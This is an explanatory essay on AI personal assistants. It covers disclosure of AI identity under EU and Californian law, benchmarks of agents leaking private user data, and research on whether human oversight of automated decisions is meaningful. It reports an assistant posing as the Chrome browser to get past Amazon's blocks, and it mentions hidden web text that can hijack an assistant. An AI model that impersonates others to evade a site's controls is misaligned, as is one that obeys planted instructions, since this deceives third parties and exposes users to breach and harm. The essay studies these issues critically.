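Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless that is obvious. This covers the restaurant host, even though the assistant works for someone else. But the article doesn't require the assistant to say whom it acts for. It also seems to be of little use to Amazon, because an assistant that clicks through a website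 is interacting with a computer.

California's law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. Stanford HAI summarises it as banning the use of a bot to intentionally mislead someone online in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A phone call to a restaurant or an email asking a friend to move lunch does not easily fit that description. Gausen and colleagues complain that neither the European law nor the Californian one gives much guidance on how an AI should disclose its identity in a live conversation.

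In July 2026, Pattison and colleagues knew of no US state law that addressed AI agents specifically. Senator Mark Warner had published a draft federal bill on agents' access to platforms a few weeks earlier. For now, a website's terms of service may impose a stricter duty on an American user's assistant than any of these laws does.

### The case for silence

Privacy is the best reason for an assistant to withhold its user's name. People can ask a restaurant about its opening hours or a clinic about its prices without giving a name, and they shouldn't lose that freedom because an assistant makes the call. Privacy does little to justify hiding that the caller is an AI, since "I'm an AI calling for a customer" reveals almost nothing about the customer.

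Avoiding discrimination is a better reason for an assistant to hide that it is an AI, at least from websites. Some sites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers have added rivals' names to the line that identifies their browser. Educated Guesswork gives the example of Chrome, whose line includes names associated with Firefox and Safari. This makes Comet's behaviour look less unusual, though the cases differ slightly because Chrome's line also contains its own name.

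Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep assistants out. Sellers pay it to show their products near the top of search results, and an assistant can ignore those placements. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. If other assistants identify themselves, Amazon can exclude them to protect its business and say that it is protecting customers. The security concern is real, though, because hidden text on a page can trick an assistant into following a stranger's instructions. Educated Guesswork accepts this but doubts that the danger to Amazon's customers is worse than the danger from ordinary browser flaws, which Amazon tolerates.

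Disclosure can also affect equal access. Wealthy people already have human assistants who shop and book for them, and AI assistants could give many more people that kind of help. Someone who finds phone calls difficult because of a speech impairment may have few alternatives. If restaurants hang up on every assistant that says it is an AI, these users lose the most from disclosure.

The host, meanwhile, has to decide whether to hold a table, whether to continue a recorded call, and how much effort to put into a friendly chat. They can't decide well if they are wrong about who or what is calling. Gausen and colleagues add that when people can't tell which callers are AIs, they may become suspicious of everyone. The deception then harms human callers too, including those who have never used an assistant.

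Pattison and colleagues propose a bargain in which assistants identify themselves, and platforms restrict them only in response to concrete risks and by the mildest means that work. Platforms would also have to disclose what they block and why. They couldn't restrict assistants to protect their own from competition, but heavy traffic could justify a limit. Some platforms told the researchers that an assistant can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for a single request.

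It seems fair for assistants to identify themselves and for sites to admit them in return, but developers control only the first part. Unless a law requires Amazon to admit assistants or Amazon changes its policy, an assistant that identifies itself there will probably be blocked. That doesn't justify claiming to be Chrome, which is false and could put the user in breach of Amazon's terms. The assistant can tell the user that the site doesn't allow it in, and leave them to finish the purchase or shop elsewhere. Users will find this annoying, and some will switch to a less scrupulous assistant, so a legal rule would work better than relying on each developer's restraint.

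### Who should control the setting?

Users shouldn't be able to stop an assistant from telling people that it is an AI. The user benefits from hiding it, while the harm falls on a host who has no access to the settings. Developers can best enforce this, and Article 50 makes it their duty. An exception makes sense when the assistant only drafts a message and the user reads and sends it, because the user has then chosen to take responsibility for the words.

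Users should normally decide whether an assistant gives their name, and a restaurant should be free to refuse a table to someone who won't give one. When the assistant makes a commitment on the user's behalf, such as a booking, it should by default give at least a name and a way to reach the user. The product's name is the easiest detail to share because it reveals little about the user. It also gives the restaurant someone to complain to if an assistant keeps booking tables for people who don't come.

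Users also need to know what the assistant said about itself and about them. Gemini's preview before a call can't include an answer that the assistant improvises when the host asks "Is that Anna?" On a website, users see even less, because browsers send their identification line in the background. Some Muse users learned of Amazon's objection to their assistant only from a pop-up, which said that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the users had agreed to.

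Agency law gives users another reason to care what their assistant says about itself. Riedl and Desai explain that a principal can be bound by a deal their agent had no permission to make, if the principal gave the third party good reason to think the agent had permission. How far courts will apply this to software is still unclear. Whatever they decide, a user would be embarrassed to learn only at the restaurant that their assistant had introduced itself as them and booked for eight. A short note after each call would prevent most such surprises, such as "I said I was an AI, gave your first name and number, and booked for two."

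## Who decides what an assistant reveals about its user?

A restaurant needs only a name and a phone number to take a booking, but an assistant with stored memories and connected accounts may also be able to reveal the user's nut allergy, debts or clinic appointments. Few users specify what it may share and with whom, so it has to judge what is appropriate each time it writes a message or makes a call.

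Most research on this problem starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026), which presents a benchmark of leaks in AI agents' conversations, gives the example of medical data, which people expect to share with a physician but not with a loan officer.

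The theory describes each flow with five parameters. The least familiar is the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or with consent. Here are two flows of the same fact:

| Parameter | Telling the restaurant | Telling the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | A nut allergy | A nut allergy |
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
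| Subject | The user | The user |
| Recipient | The host and the kitchen | The user's manager |
| Transmission principle | Shared so that the kitchen can prepare a safe meal | Volunteered as the reason for missing a meeting |

Only the last two rows differ, but the restaurant needs the information and the manager doesn't. Telling the employer can also be appropriate, for instance if the user asks the assistant to mention the allergy to whoever is ordering the team's lunch. So neither "never share health information" nor "the allergy isn't secret" would work as a rule for the assistant.

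An assistant may also reveal information about people other than its user. If a dinner guest is allergic to nuts, the restaurant needs to know that someone at the table has the allergy, but it probably doesn't need the guest's name.

### Nine versions of the same message

People rarely treat disclosure as all or nothing. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much disclosure people accept. For each of 60 scenarios in which someone shares information against a general privacy norm, the researchers wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived partner violence. The least revealing version reads "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing names her as Emily and mentions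 her morning jogs at the park, the support meeting she attended and her first therapy session.

The 169 participants, all in the US, mostly rated ten scenarios each. Each participant kept one role throughout, as the sender, the recipient or the subject. In half the conditions the sender wrote the message, and in the other half the sender's AI assistant sent it automatically. Each scenario had nine versions, and participants answered yes or no to each. The study treated each set of nine answers as one "boundary" and collected 1,650 of them. Participants accepted all nine versions in 15% of the boundaries and rejected all nine in 13%. In the other 72% they accepted some versions and rejected others, so a simple permission to share or not share would usually misrepresent people's wishes.

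Delegation to an AI made people less willing to accept messages that identified someone, but it didn't make them reject disclosure in general. In a follow-up analysis, recipients were less likely to accept fully identifiable messages if an AI sent them, by 28 to 30 percentage points when the information was about the sender and 13 to 15 points when it was about a third person. An AI sender made recipients 14 to 16 points more likely to accept a detailed message about a third person that didn't identify that person. Senders sharing their own information accepted two of the three fully identifiable versions about 24 points less often when an AI was sending them. The analysis found no clear change among people whose information someone else was sharing.

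Privacy may not fully explain the senders' reluctance. In one scenario, the fully identifiable version begins "Jane here", so an assistant that sends it writes as though it were Jane. Some participants may have objected to that, especially since a message from Jane's account usually reveals who it is about anyway. The participants were also judging prepared messages in imagined situations. Still, the result is a reason not to learn a user's boundaries from their sent mail, because people may not want an assistant to send what they would happily write themselves.

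### What people miss in a draft

Users could check each message before the assistant sends it. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) found that 64% of their participants would prefer this to having messages sent automatically. The study also tested how well participants checked the messages.

Each of 300 US participants received one of six tasks, such as answering a mother's question about work or posting a trip update on Facebook. They wrote their own message, then read an assistant's draft and chose which they preferred, or said that both looked good. The drafts had been picked because they contained every sensitive item being tested, but the researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. The researchers then listed the sensitive items, explained who would receive them and whom they affected, and asked participants how harmful it would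 be to share each one.

Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the assistant's draft or thought both messages were good. On average, participants' own messages disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. If "both look good" counts as accepting the assistant's draft, this rose to 55.0% in the messages they accepted, and the number of people whose message contained something they considered harmful rose from 71 to 181. If it doesn't count, the average share disclosed was 38.4%.

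Only 85 participants (28%) rejected the assistant's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 80 saw no harm in the disclosures even after the researchers' explanation, so it would be unfair to say they missed anything. But 64 people accepted a draft that contained a harmful disclosure, then recognised the harm once the researchers pointed it out. More than half of these 64 had praised the draft for its detail. A further 38 avoided the leak mainly by luck, because they preferred their own message for reasons such as its personal tone.

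A leak can make a draft more attractive, since an update with specific facts seems more useful than a vague one. A reviewer checking whether a message is accurate and well written may approve it without asking who else will learn those facts.

Participants couldn't edit the drafts, whereas a real user could delete one sentence and send the rest. The data was also invented, and people may guard it less carefully than their own. But Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a message first may have made participants more attentive than ordinary users, who would see only the assistant's draft. Mentions of privacy concerns rose from 15% to 37% after the researchers showed people what the draft disclosed and to whom. A review screen could do the same, for example by showing "This tells your manager about your clinic appointment" next to the draft. It is less certain that users would keep reading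 such notes, given how people respond to repeated approval prompts.

### When the information belongs to someone else

Participants in the same study tended to rate disclosing other people's information as less harmful than disclosing their own. One participant, playing a therapist, wrote a post that named the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober. An assistant that learned from this user would learn to reveal patients' private information.

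Guo and colleagues argue that the user shouldn't be the only one to decide what an assistant reveals about another person. That seems right, because a friend who confided in the user isn't there to object and may not know that an assistant reads the user's messages. The assistant can't ask every friend for permission, so a reasonable default would be to leave out names and identifying details unless the task requires them, and to raise the issue with the user when it does. The user's instructions should carry less weight for information about other people than for information about the user.

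### How much current assistants leak

The drafts in Zhang and colleagues' study came from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, when GPT-4 was a leading model. In one case, an assistant used a man's calendar to write to his manager and revealed that he was talking to other companies about a job. Current models are far more capable, but they still reveal private information.

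*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. An agent here is a model combined with the software that connects it to its tools. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes details from a background check that the hiring manager shouldn't see. The agents leaked at least one protected item in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest. The same Opus 5 model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when run in OpenClaw, so the model alone doesn't determine how much an assistant leaks. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a developer who measured only task completion would not have noticed the leaks.

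These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers wrote instructions that invite oversharing without requesting it, such as asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between kinds of information are more useful. On average, agents leaked 17% of protected credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They seem to be better at recognising information that looks secret in any setting than information that is harmless in one setting and revealing in another.

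An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. For example, if it books a work trip for someone with diabetes and asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the coordinator could guess the condition. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving five models the memories of ten invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Another model then read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user.

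The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive records. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when those records were absent. The table gives the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare.

| Model | Stated the fact | Let the reader guess it | Met the task's requirements |
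|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

A test that searched only for the word "diabetes" would give GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect score, even though the reader could sometimes guess the condition. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference to how often the reader could guess. Removing the name of the condition from the model's memory also made little difference, because a list of glucose monitors and insulin is just as revealing.

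The test is strict in two ways. It counts a case as a leak if any of five replies reveals the fact, and the guesser was told to look for private attributes, which a busy hotel clerk wouldn't do. But a company could run the same kind of model on every message it receives. Messages with several readers are even riskier. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a benchmark in which assistants leaked substantially more in group conversations, where a disclosure has to be appropriate for everyone present.

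### Norms and individual preferences

Developers could prevent many of the worst leaks by training assistants to follow general privacy norms, but those norms don't show what a particular user wants. When Guo and colleagues compared people who had the same scenario, role and sender, pairs agreed on an average of 59% of the nine versions, compared with the 50% expected if people answered yes or no at random. The same person's boundaries in different scenarios matched 64% of the time, so labelling a user "very private" would also be a weak guide to what they want. Age and attitudes to AI had no clear effect on what people accepted. People with a greater need for privacy were more wary of identifying details, but not of disclosure overall.

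Privacy norms can be too strict for some users and too lax for others. The messages that participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote themselves had a leakage rate of 26.5% by PrivacyLens's labels, but 15.7% by the participants' own standards. For a book editor posting literary news, the figures were 23% and 2%. However, 64 participants objected to details that the labels didn't cover. An assistant that followed the labels perfectly would have withheld details that some participants were happy to share, while revealing details that others wanted kept private.

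Learning from a user's past decisions helps to some extent. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of the same 169 people to test whether 12 models could predict a person's choices in a new scenario. Participants had accepted almost exactly half of the messages, so always guessing "yes" would be right about half the time. After seeing six of the person's earlier boundaries, GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.0%, so the best models still misjudged more than a quarter of the messages. Newer models may do better, but more examples might not help much, since going from four to six improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. For most models, personalisation also changed the balance between sharing too much and sharing too little, instead of reducing both errors.

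### The harm in saying too little

An assistant that reveals nothing would do well on a leakage test but be useless, so Huang and colleagues also score whether replies meet the task's requirements. However, they count only requirements that the user's memory states explicitly. An assistant would lose no points for failing to ask about a fridge, even though a traveller with insulin might arrive with nowhere to store it.

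Weakening an assistant's memory to prevent leaks burdens some users more than others. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. They usually stated a need, and cared more that the assistant followed the instruction than that it knew about their disability. One observed that the assistant "doesn't ask", so users have to work out in advance what might be relevant. Seven found memory attractive despite its drawbacks for privacy. If a developer weakens memory, these users have to explain themselves again in every conversation.

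An assistant could prevent many leaks of private information by stating what the user needs without saying why. For example, it can ask whether a hotel room has a fridge without mentioning the user's medication. This doesn't always work. A kitchen may read "no nuts, please" as a dislike and take less care than it would over an allergy. The assistant should mention the allergy in that case, because the user's safety depends on it.

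Huang and colleagues also suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires. An assistant that can't see the diabetes records when it confirms a flight can't hint at them. But with a strict filter, the assistant would also have had no reason to ask about the fridge. For cases like this, they recommend that the assistant explain the risk and let the user decide whether the help is worth the possible disclosure.

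### What the settings cover

Users have few suitable controls for setting such limits in advance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports an October audit of the documentation for 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. Some controls don't apply to every product, so the totals vary.

| Documented control | Products that offer it |
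|---|---|
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Choose which connected services and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 |
| Opt out of review by the company's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

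Companies documented what happens by default for only 40% of the settings and actions in the audit. The names of conversation modes can also mislead. Perplexity keeps "incognito" conversations for 24 hours, Gemini keeps "temporary" ones for 72 hours, and Claude keeps "incognito" ones for 30 days. The audit covers what companies document and doesn't test whether the controls work.

Most of these controls limit what the developer does with the user's data, and do much less to limit what the assistant tells a restaurant or a manager. A user may be able to disconnect a service, but none of the 32 types of control in the audit lets the user specify who may receive a particular kind of information, as in "tell restaurants about my allergy, but nobody at work". In terms of contextual integrity, users can switch off a sender or a recipient but can't specify which flows of information are appropriate.

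Even that kind of setting would apply only to the first recipient. Kochar and colleagues describe a trip in which the user's assistant hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the assistant they started with. The researchers built prototypes that attach the user's privacy preferences to each message along the chain, and found that this often reduced usefulness only slightly. But current protocols for communication between agents have no standard field for these preferences, and a user can't easily check whether a company further down the chain has honoured them.

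Users should have the final say over information about themselves, but they can't be expected to fill in a form covering every fact and every recipient. General norms are a sensible starting point, and the assistant should choose the least revealing wording that completes the task. Users can then add rules for the few facts they care about most. If a sensitive detail would help but the user hasn't said whether to share it, the assistant should ask, naming the detail and the person who will receive it.

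## What makes human review of an automated decision meaningful?

When an assistant asks its user before revealing a diagnosis, the protection this gives depends on how well the user reviews the request. For decades, researchers have studied how well people review what automated systems propose, mostly among people who do this for work, such as pilots, benefits officers and lenders. Meanwhile, many governments have allowed automated decisions on condition that a person oversees them.

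### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can, leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part, and ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly. But the organisation installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator can't verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Bainbridge's conclusion in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

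Automation also takes away the practice that operators need. A pilot who rarely flies by hand gets worse at it, but has to take over when the automation fails, usually in an emergency. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The pilots couldn't respond when the automated systems failed, partly because they had relied on those systems without understanding them well enough.

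### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system suggesting how suspicious each one was. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

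Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that automation bias is most likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. People grow careless when nothing goes wrong for a while. A more reliable assistant could therefore have less attentive users.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose a system like this is right in 95 cases out of 100, and an officer agrees with it 95 times. The officer might have caught all five mistakes and made 100 correct decisions, or accepted all five, overruled five correct assessments, and made only 90 correct decisions. The agreement rate is the same either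 way, even though the second result is worse than the 95 correct decisions the officer would have made by accepting every recommendation unread.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green disputes the view, common among legal scholars and regulators, that frequent overrides are a sign of real oversight. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials have discretion to depart from the machine's advice. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input, but don't define it precisely.

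Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government settings, and an agency can escape the rule by adding someone who rubber-stamps the result. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London considered a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

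The usual requirements for meaningful oversight don't ensure that reviewers catch errors. Policies typically expect reviewers to understand the algorithm, but experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Policies also expect reviewers to weigh all the evidence independently, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

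The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

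Green would keep human reviewers but make agencies justify relying on them. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green would allow mostly or fully automated decisions when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion. People should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires a lot of discretion. In other cases people should lead, and the algorithm should contribute only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

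Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on human oversight mixed, and warn against abandoning oversight because it sometimes fails. People have caught machine errors in real settings. Green acknowledges, for example, that staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Design can also help. A system can give a reviewer a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and decide alone only when the list has a single entry. In some tasks, people choosing from such lists were more accurate than people choosing freely. Green also accepts that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's can improve results, and calls it an open question how effective human oversight can become.

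Much of Green's evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the reviewer has no special knowledge of the answer. A user reviewing an assistant's restaurant booking, however, knows their own tastes better than the assistant does. Green's argument therefore applies less to judging whether they would enjoy the restaurant than to judging whether its cancellation fee is normal or whether the assistant missed a better table.

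### Who takes the blame

Poor oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the overseer takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for how they had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they weren't responsible for the department leaders' decision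 to use it.

Overseers may not feel responsible for an outcome if they had no meaningful choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. An organisation that gives overseers no real options may therefore leave them to take the public blame for outcomes they never felt in charge of.

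A private user can end up in a similar position. In the Amazon case, the appeals court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, although Perplexity had decided how its assistant would identify itself. If the user approved a bad purchase when prompted, the developer can also point to that approval.

### Testing the dinner booking

Sterz and colleagues assume that human oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They propose that an effective overseer needs four things, which are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. On their account, someone who has the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so a person in a moral crumple zone often isn't responsible. The dinner booking meets some of these conditions better than others.

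*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A user who approves the brief before the call can change the time or forbid outdoor tables, and can usually cancel afterwards. But once the host has heard the user's name or allergy, nobody can undo the disclosure. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a broken stop button. Another example would be a cancel button that closes the task in the app without telling the restaurant.

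*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act, including the risks and how to prevent them. The booking is weakest here, because the right to refuse is of little use without information, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. A user with a severe allergy needs to know what the host said about nuts, but doesn't need a transcript, since Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge.

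*Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to stay focused on the task, and give the example of someone whose mind inevitably wanders while overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. A user who gets the prompt during a meeting may be able to read it but unable to think about it. Delaying the prompt until after the meeting would help, unless the restaurant will only hold the table for a few minutes.

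*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Users have every reason to avoid a bad dinner, but less reason to worry about the money a restaurant loses when they book three tables and cancel two. Professionals also have difficulty giving other people's interests proper weight. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by the EDPS, tested 1,400 professionals in experiments on hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

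### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS used these four conditions in its September 2025 report, which lists twelve mistaken assumptions organisations make about oversight. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave. The report illustrates each with a case or study.

| Mistaken assumption | Illustration |
|---|---|
| **Technology** | |
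| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and crashed, killing someone |
| The system will hand over to a person in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| **Interaction** | |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate |
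| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change how the UK exams regulator's grading algorithm worked in 2020 |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
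| Overseers have workable ways to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had too much work, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong recommendations led to worse choices of antidepressant treatment |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
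| **Behaviour** | |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in using a risk score for partner violence |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices, and many issued them without proper review |

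The EDPS picked cases in which oversight failed, so they show how it fails but not how often. Some cases fit more than one row. The Polish advisers, for instance, lacked authority as much as tools.

The assumption about handing over is especially relevant to personal assistants. Gemini can refer a restaurant's request back to the user only if it recognises that the request is outside the brief. If the user has ruled out outdoor tables and the host offers a table on the terrace, an assistant that doesn't recognise that the terrace is outdoors will accept it without asking the user.

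### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions about a person that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, including where a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. European privacy regulators have said that a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement.

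The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, as part of a package of changes to digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a compromise text circulated among member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in March.

Article 14 of the AI Act is about how companies build systems. High-risk AI systems must have a design that allows people to oversee them effectively while in use, in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The high-risk category includes certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and public administration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

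- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

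Article 14 doesn't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Sterz and colleagues found that Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely addresses fitting intentions. They also noticed that it requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the dinner example, the input includes the stored preferences the assistant used, and users who can't see those preferences won't discover that they list them as vegetarian. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is also weak, since the evidence Green collected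 suggests that awareness isn't enough.

Whether human review is meaningful will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. Establishing that people press a stop button when they should would take an experiment, because a checklist could confirm only that the button exists.

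### Why these rules fit a private user poorly

Both laws mainly address organisations that make decisions about other people. If a bank uses AI to score a loan applicant, the applicant needs protection, the bank has duties, and a bank employee can check the score. When an assistant books dinner, the same person benefits from the decision, gives the instructions and checks the result, usually without any training.

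Article 22 gives this person little protection. A dinner reservation is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect on the user, and the assistant is acting for them rather than judging them. Even for a more serious task, such as choosing a loan to apply for, Article 22 might not apply if the user approves the choice, even without reading it, because the decision might no longer count as solely automated.

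Booking restaurants isn't among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably won't apply to most of what a personal assistant does. The Act also assumes that a "deployer", an organisation or professional using the system, will assign someone to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 3* excludes personal, non-professional use from that definition, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* confirms that private individuals don't have a deployer's obligations. This exemption is sensible for tasks like booking a table, but it means no deployer has a duty to train the user or give them time to review. Developers have other duties, but Article 14's oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems.

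Many of the remedies researchers recommend also assume a workplace. The EDPS suggests training overseers on past failures, giving them enough time and having a second person check important decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that making the work satisfying and motivating could encourage fitting intentions. People who get an assistant to save time are unlikely to want the work of overseeing it, even if that work is made more fulfilling.

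Having one person in all these roles has an advantage. A welfare officer who approves a wrong debt notice doesn't have to pay the debt, but a user who approves a bad restaurant booking is affected by it. Users therefore have a strong reason to check for mistakes that affect them, and they notice those mistakes quickly. They have much less reason to check for mistakes that affect others, such as the restaurant or a friend whose secret the assistant reveals. For those mistakes, a developer shouldn't count the user's approval as an independent review.

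### Does using an assistant erode the ability to check it?

Bainbridge's concern about fading skills has returned with AI agents. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. As the agent does more, the user practises less and so becomes less able to recognise when something has gone wrong.

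The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. Some of the studies it cites found declining skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who used AI or automation extensively. One found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Another found that experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

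These findings support the claim that people often lose skills, or pay less attention, when a machine does the work. They don't directly show that overseeing agents makes people lastingly worse at it. Writing an essay with a language model isn't oversight, and a programmer who takes shortcuts may be saving effort rather than losing a skill. To settle the question, researchers would have to spend months following people who oversee agents, and compare how well they catch planted errors with how well a similar group who do the tasks themselves catch them.

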